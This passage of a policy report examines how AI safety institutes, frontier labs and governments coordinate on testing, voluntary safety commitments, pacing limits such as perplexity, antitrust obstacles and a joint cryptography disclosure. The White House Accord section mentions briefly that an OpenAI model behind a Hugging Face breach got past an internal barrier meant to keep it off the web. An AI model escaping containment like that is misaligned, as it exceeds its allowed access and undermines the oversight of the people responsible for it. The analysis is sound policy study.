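China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in discussions abroad. It is closer to a coalition than to a single testing agency like UK AISI, but its members do test models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of severe risks in Chinese and American models.

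No Chinese organisation appears among the participants in the network's three exercises, but China has discussed AI with other countries outside the network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which researchers from both countries helped set common priorities for safety research. Singapore is a member of the network and on good terms with Beijing, so it would be a natural host for a first joint test with China.

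Such a test could begin as the 2024 pilot did, with an open model and harmless benchmarks. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and engineers would learn whether they could reproduce each other's results. They would need to be able to do this before either government trusted the other's claims about a dangerous model. British and American testers have already examined China's Kimi K3 without its developer's involvement, so a Chinese team could repeat some of the less sensitive tests and compare scores.

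### Which coordination tasks the network performs

The network mostly works on common standards, mainly for methods of measurement. It doesn't set limits on model capabilities. Its members also share some warnings, but the most important ones have come from UK AISI and CAISI, acting alone or together. The other eight members may have little to report until they get earlier access to models.

The network contributes to verification indirectly, by helping to develop the reliable tests an inspector would need to tell whether a lab has trained a forbidden model. But it has no inspectors, no right to enter a data centre and no way to find a model that a lab hides. It also does not organise a slowdown, and no member has given it the authority to.

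### What more labs among the members would change

Whether the network covers new labs depends on where governments build them. A lab in France, Japan or South Korea would answer to a member, but one in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore would not unless the network admitted more countries. All seven founders of EFAI are already connected to the network because the EU is a member.

A new lab in a member country could make joint testing within the network more feasible. France, for example, could offer the other institutes an unreleased European model and ask for early access to an American one in return. Britain had nothing comparable to trade in September. The host country's institute could also hire people who had trained large models.

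But a new host might treat its own lab as the White House treated Anthropic and OpenAI. Each government could insist on testing its own lab's models first and withhold the results until it had fixed its own systems. If each review took 30 days, foreign testers would miss about a third of the time a typical new model spends in the lead. Disputes about method would also become more heated. A nine-point gap between two teams' results is an interesting puzzle when they are testing Llama, but it could cause a diplomatic quarrel if it determined whether a French model could be sold in the United States.

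There are already signs of this caution. The multilingual report names both models but doesn't identify which scored worse. One of them is from Mistral, a French company, and the French institute took part in the exercise. The network had a good reason, since it wanted to improve methods. It wasn't trying to rank models, a point the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) makes about the later exercise. But buyers and regulators would find a ranking useful, and members will be less willing to publish one as more of them have a lab that might come last.

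Closer agreement on methods also makes institutes more likely to miss the same dangers. Suppose two institutes each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their tests are fully independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent, but if they run the same test in the same way, it stays at 20 percent. Members should therefore agree on how to score and report results but continue to design different tests.

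A few more labs in member countries would probably strengthen the network's technical work but make its members slower to share results. They could limit the delay by agreeing now that at least one foreign institute may test each new frontier model at the same time as the host country's institute. France, Japan and South Korea have little to lose from such a rule while their labs are behind. The United States would give up the most, and the other members' best argument is that the rule would guarantee it the same access if one of their labs ever took the lead.

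## Whether labs in one country coordinate more easily than labs in several

Safety institutes can agree on how to measure a model, but only labs and governments can agree to hold one back. Labs have signed several safety agreements since 2024, some within one country and some across borders. If sharing a government makes coordination easier, agreements within one country should be stricter or better kept than those across borders, but so far they have mostly just been quicker to reach.

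| Agreement | Signers | Main promises | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies (four joined later): 11 American, three Chinese, two South Korean, two Emirati, one Canadian, one French | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks pass a set limit | None beyond publication | None |
| Chinese AI safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, testing, data security, openness | No outside inspection | None |
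| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all American | Monitor models and fix the problems found | Internal and outside audits | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Share alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

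### How the American labs reached an accord

Pressure for a slowdown came first from inside the American labs. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said the recent break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

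In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to slow down so that prevention could keep up.

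Altman agreed almost at once. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised to match Anthropic's plan to admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the call too, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The heads of four rival labs had now publicly said they wanted to slow down.

The accord their companies signed at the White House on 29 September was much milder. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

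Auditors who report to a company's own board can help an honest company find its mistakes, but they are much less useful to a rival that wants to know whether everyone else is complying. The accord also included little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of these practices, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web. The accord's modest demands fit Barrett's finding that agreements among nearly all parties hold when there is little to gain from them.

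President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan expects no slowdown from the accord because it leaves every lab free to choose its own speed.

The six competitors reached the accord 17 days after Altman's reply to Amodei, which is very fast. No foreign government could have convened all six. But the president who did opposes new safety rules, so it isn't surprising that the accord set no limit on the pace of AI development. A single host government makes an agreement easier to reach, but its preferences also strongly affect how much the agreement can require.

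### The search for a limit both labs could measure

The accord did not limit how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

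They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before seeing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came, the loss L and the perplexity are

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^L.

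A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Even to use this simple measure, labs would have to agree on a test text and on scoring models per character rather than per token. If a second lab cuts text into tokens twice as long, an equally good model would have a perplexity of 64 instead of 8 on the same text, because each of its predictions covers two of the first lab's tokens (8 × 8 = 64). American labs could probably settle both points in a few meetings. Agreeing with a Chinese lab would be harder, because a test in English might make a model trained largely on Chinese look weaker than it is.

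Pachocki had already published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5. He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in turn published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

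Kaplan also explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss is measured after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and labs could get around it by doing more reinforcement learning.

Other measures could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In Gan's model, a common rule would control the division of computing power, so that figure may be the most useful of the three for a slowdown. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check the numbers from inside the company.

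This exchange is the best evidence that rivals in one country can build trust quickly. Each lab disclosed some commercially useful secrets, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when labs can see each other's internal progress. But both labs were still only publishing figures. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", a disadvantage that a shared limit is supposed to prevent.

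### Antitrust law and the bills in Congress

American labs also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to restrict output with great suspicion, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even a small chance of prosecution may deter labs from cooperation that would clearly be beneficial.

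The antitrust risk varies with the type of cooperation. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, is fairly safe because it doesn't restrict what either company sells. Sharing accident reports is also fairly safe, unless the reports reveal product plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are all American, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, although few details are public. A promise to stop training at the same capability level is much riskier. Companies used to be able to consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on collaboration between competitors, but the agencies withdrew them in 2024.

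Felstead suggests new guidance, or a legal safe harbour modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Pachocki's proposal may also reduce the risk, because each lab would adopt the limits individually. American law generally lets rivals act alike as long as they haven't agreed to do so, though regulators can object when one company publicly invites its rivals to cut output.

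A private agreement among labs in several countries might have to satisfy the competition authorities in each. A law that imposes the same limit on everyone mostly avoids this problem, because companies that obey it aren't conspiring. This is one reason a slowdown probably needs governments even if every lab wants it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally.

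Three major bills would do part of what Amodei wants. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence.

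Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, its speed limits would probably not apply until the second half of 2028, about when a European lab could first train a frontier model at one of the planned gigafactories. American law could then keep that lab's products out of the United States, but it couldn't stop the training run.

### The cryptography disclosure

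Sharing a government has helped labs most with warnings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The findings don't affect newer encryption standards, and both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

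Although the two companies compete for nearly everything, they both kept the discovery secret and agreed on what to say about it. It helped that both had an obvious government to tell. A Chinese lab with the same discovery would presumably have told Beijing, which might have preferred to use the weaknesses for spying, though Washington could be tempted to do the same. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the findings were new and valid after the United States briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Other governments depended on Washington to decide whom to brief.

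Keeping the weaknesses secret will not protect anyone for long. If Chinese labs stay seven months behind American public models, which are about two months behind internal ones, one of them could find the same weaknesses around September 2027, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched. Many other organisations will take longer to switch. Knowing that the weaknesses exist may also help others find them sooner, as the release of o1 probably sped up work on other reasoning models. Each new lab near the frontier makes it more likely that somebody will find the weaknesses and handle the discovery badly.

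### Who kept the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best test of coordination across borders because they set a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. By March 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ones from 12 of the 20 signers.

| Home country | Signers | Published by March 2025 | Not on METR's list |
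|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024), Magic (mid-2024), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (February 2025), Nvidia (early 2025) | IBM, Inflection |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver (mid-2024) | Samsung |
| UAE | 2 | G42 (February 2025) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere (February 2025) | |
| France | 1 | | Mistral |
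| China | 3 | | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine of the 11 American companies had published a framework, compared with three of the nine others. The American figure overstates the pledge's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Without them, the figure is six out of eight. Most of those six published in the last days before the deadline, and xAI published only a draft, so the pledge seems to have prompted companies that would otherwise have waited.

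The difference has causes other than nationality. The American signers include nearly all the companies then at the frontier, which had dangerous capabilities to write about and faced questions about them from customers and journalists. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute were well behind and could more easily claim that the problem wasn't theirs yet. But EFAI and the labs that South Korea and Japan are funding will also be behind for years, so the poor record of labs behind the frontier still matters in judging the effects of spreading labs across more countries.

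Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do it anyway. No inspector checks whether a company would stop if risks passed the limit it set.

### The Paris Call and China's own commitments

The newest cross-border agreement is weaker than the one from Seoul. The French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

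Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later. Both agreements are voluntary, so the burden of signing can hardly explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Trump had far more power over them than Macron did, and their own government was not taking part in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so labs will sign agreements abroad, but a home government can probably get signatures from companies that would ignore an invitation from any other government.

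China shows a similar pattern. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with government backing. They promised dedicated safety teams, tests for dangerous behaviour, data security and more openness. These commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul ones, but they don't include the promise to define unacceptable risks and to stop if a model reaches them. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, did not sign the Seoul commitments.

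The United States and China can therefore each bring their own labs together. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge alongside the leading American labs, and none of the three appeared on METR's list. Separate domestic promises can't replace a shared set, because neither country has agreed to let the other check anything.

### Whether a lab's home country predicts its safety practice

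The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. The other five scored close to 1: xAI 1.17, Zhipu 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98.

The five American companies averaged 1.87 and the three Chinese ones 1.04. If nationality made no difference, the Chinese companies would rank this low in only two of the 56 possible combinations, or 3.6 percent of the time. But the gap comes mostly from the top three companies, all of them American. The other two American companies average 1.14, almost the same as the Chinese ones. Meta, which is in the same state as Anthropic and OpenAI, scored slightly below Zhipu.

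The index also gives credit for practices more common at American companies, such as publishing safety policies and protecting whistleblowers. Chinese companies rely more on meeting government rules and less on writing their own. Zhipu and DeepSeek scored 0.62 and 0.37 in July 2025, and such a large rise in five months probably reflects changes in what they disclosed as well as in what they did.

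That edition included no French, Korean, Japanese or Emirati companies, so it isn't a basis for predicting how a new lab in one of those countries would behave. The results for American companies suggest that founders and management matter a lot. A government can at least choose the founders and managers of a lab it is planning, which it can't do for a lab that already exists.

### What the British and UN proposals would add

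Two new proposals would bring in more governments. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

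The G20 has the better membership. It includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so the main likely host of frontier labs outside it is the United Arab Emirates. A G20 compact would be the first agreement in this comparison to commit both the American and Chinese governments. But the G20 decides by consensus and has no inspectors, and Burnham's four subjects don't include a limit on speed. The compact's most useful result might be a common duty to report accidents, which would bring the United States and China, the two most important missing countries, into the Paris Call's alerts.

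The UN would include everyone, but Chatham House warns that its consensus process can reduce an agreement to the weakest terms that all members will accept. Chatham House also thinks a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to meet the deadline. Independent oversight is still the right thing to ask for, since none of the four agreements above provides it across borders.

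### What an American agreement leaves out

An agreement among American labs would cover nearly the whole frontier today. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI development alone, argues that it is the only country able to produce a frontier model, and that the case for needing a global agreement assumes China would overtake it. Anthropic calls Chinese labs "not far behind", but thinks that limited computing power holds them back and that they have stayed close partly by copying American models.

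Both views can be right, because labs that copy the leader can stay close behind it and still have trouble passing it. Based on scaling01's trend lines, American labs could probably slow down for some months, perhaps a year, before Chinese labs caught up, and for longer before a lab in Europe or the Gulf did. If American labs also released less, the labs behind them would have less to copy.

A pause at the present level wouldn't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, though. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Labs that are behind could still reach the present level, at which models can already build complete cyberattacks. American labs could use the time to strengthen defences, but they couldn't withdraw a Chinese or French open-weight model.

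Foreign governments may not trust the motives behind an American agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown on terms written by the leading labs could easily protect their lead. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai also stresses that Anthropic attached strict limitations to an earlier proposal for a pause. Middle powers that believed the Americans were only protecting their business would have another reason to build their own labs.

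The American labs could answer this suspicion by letting foreign evaluators join American ones in checking their limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to admit outside evaluators, so they could include British, French or Singaporean testers, though the White House might object as it did in September. China would still want more proof than the word of American companies. But negotiating would be easier with labs that had already slowed down, and could show it, than with labs that asked everyone else to go first.
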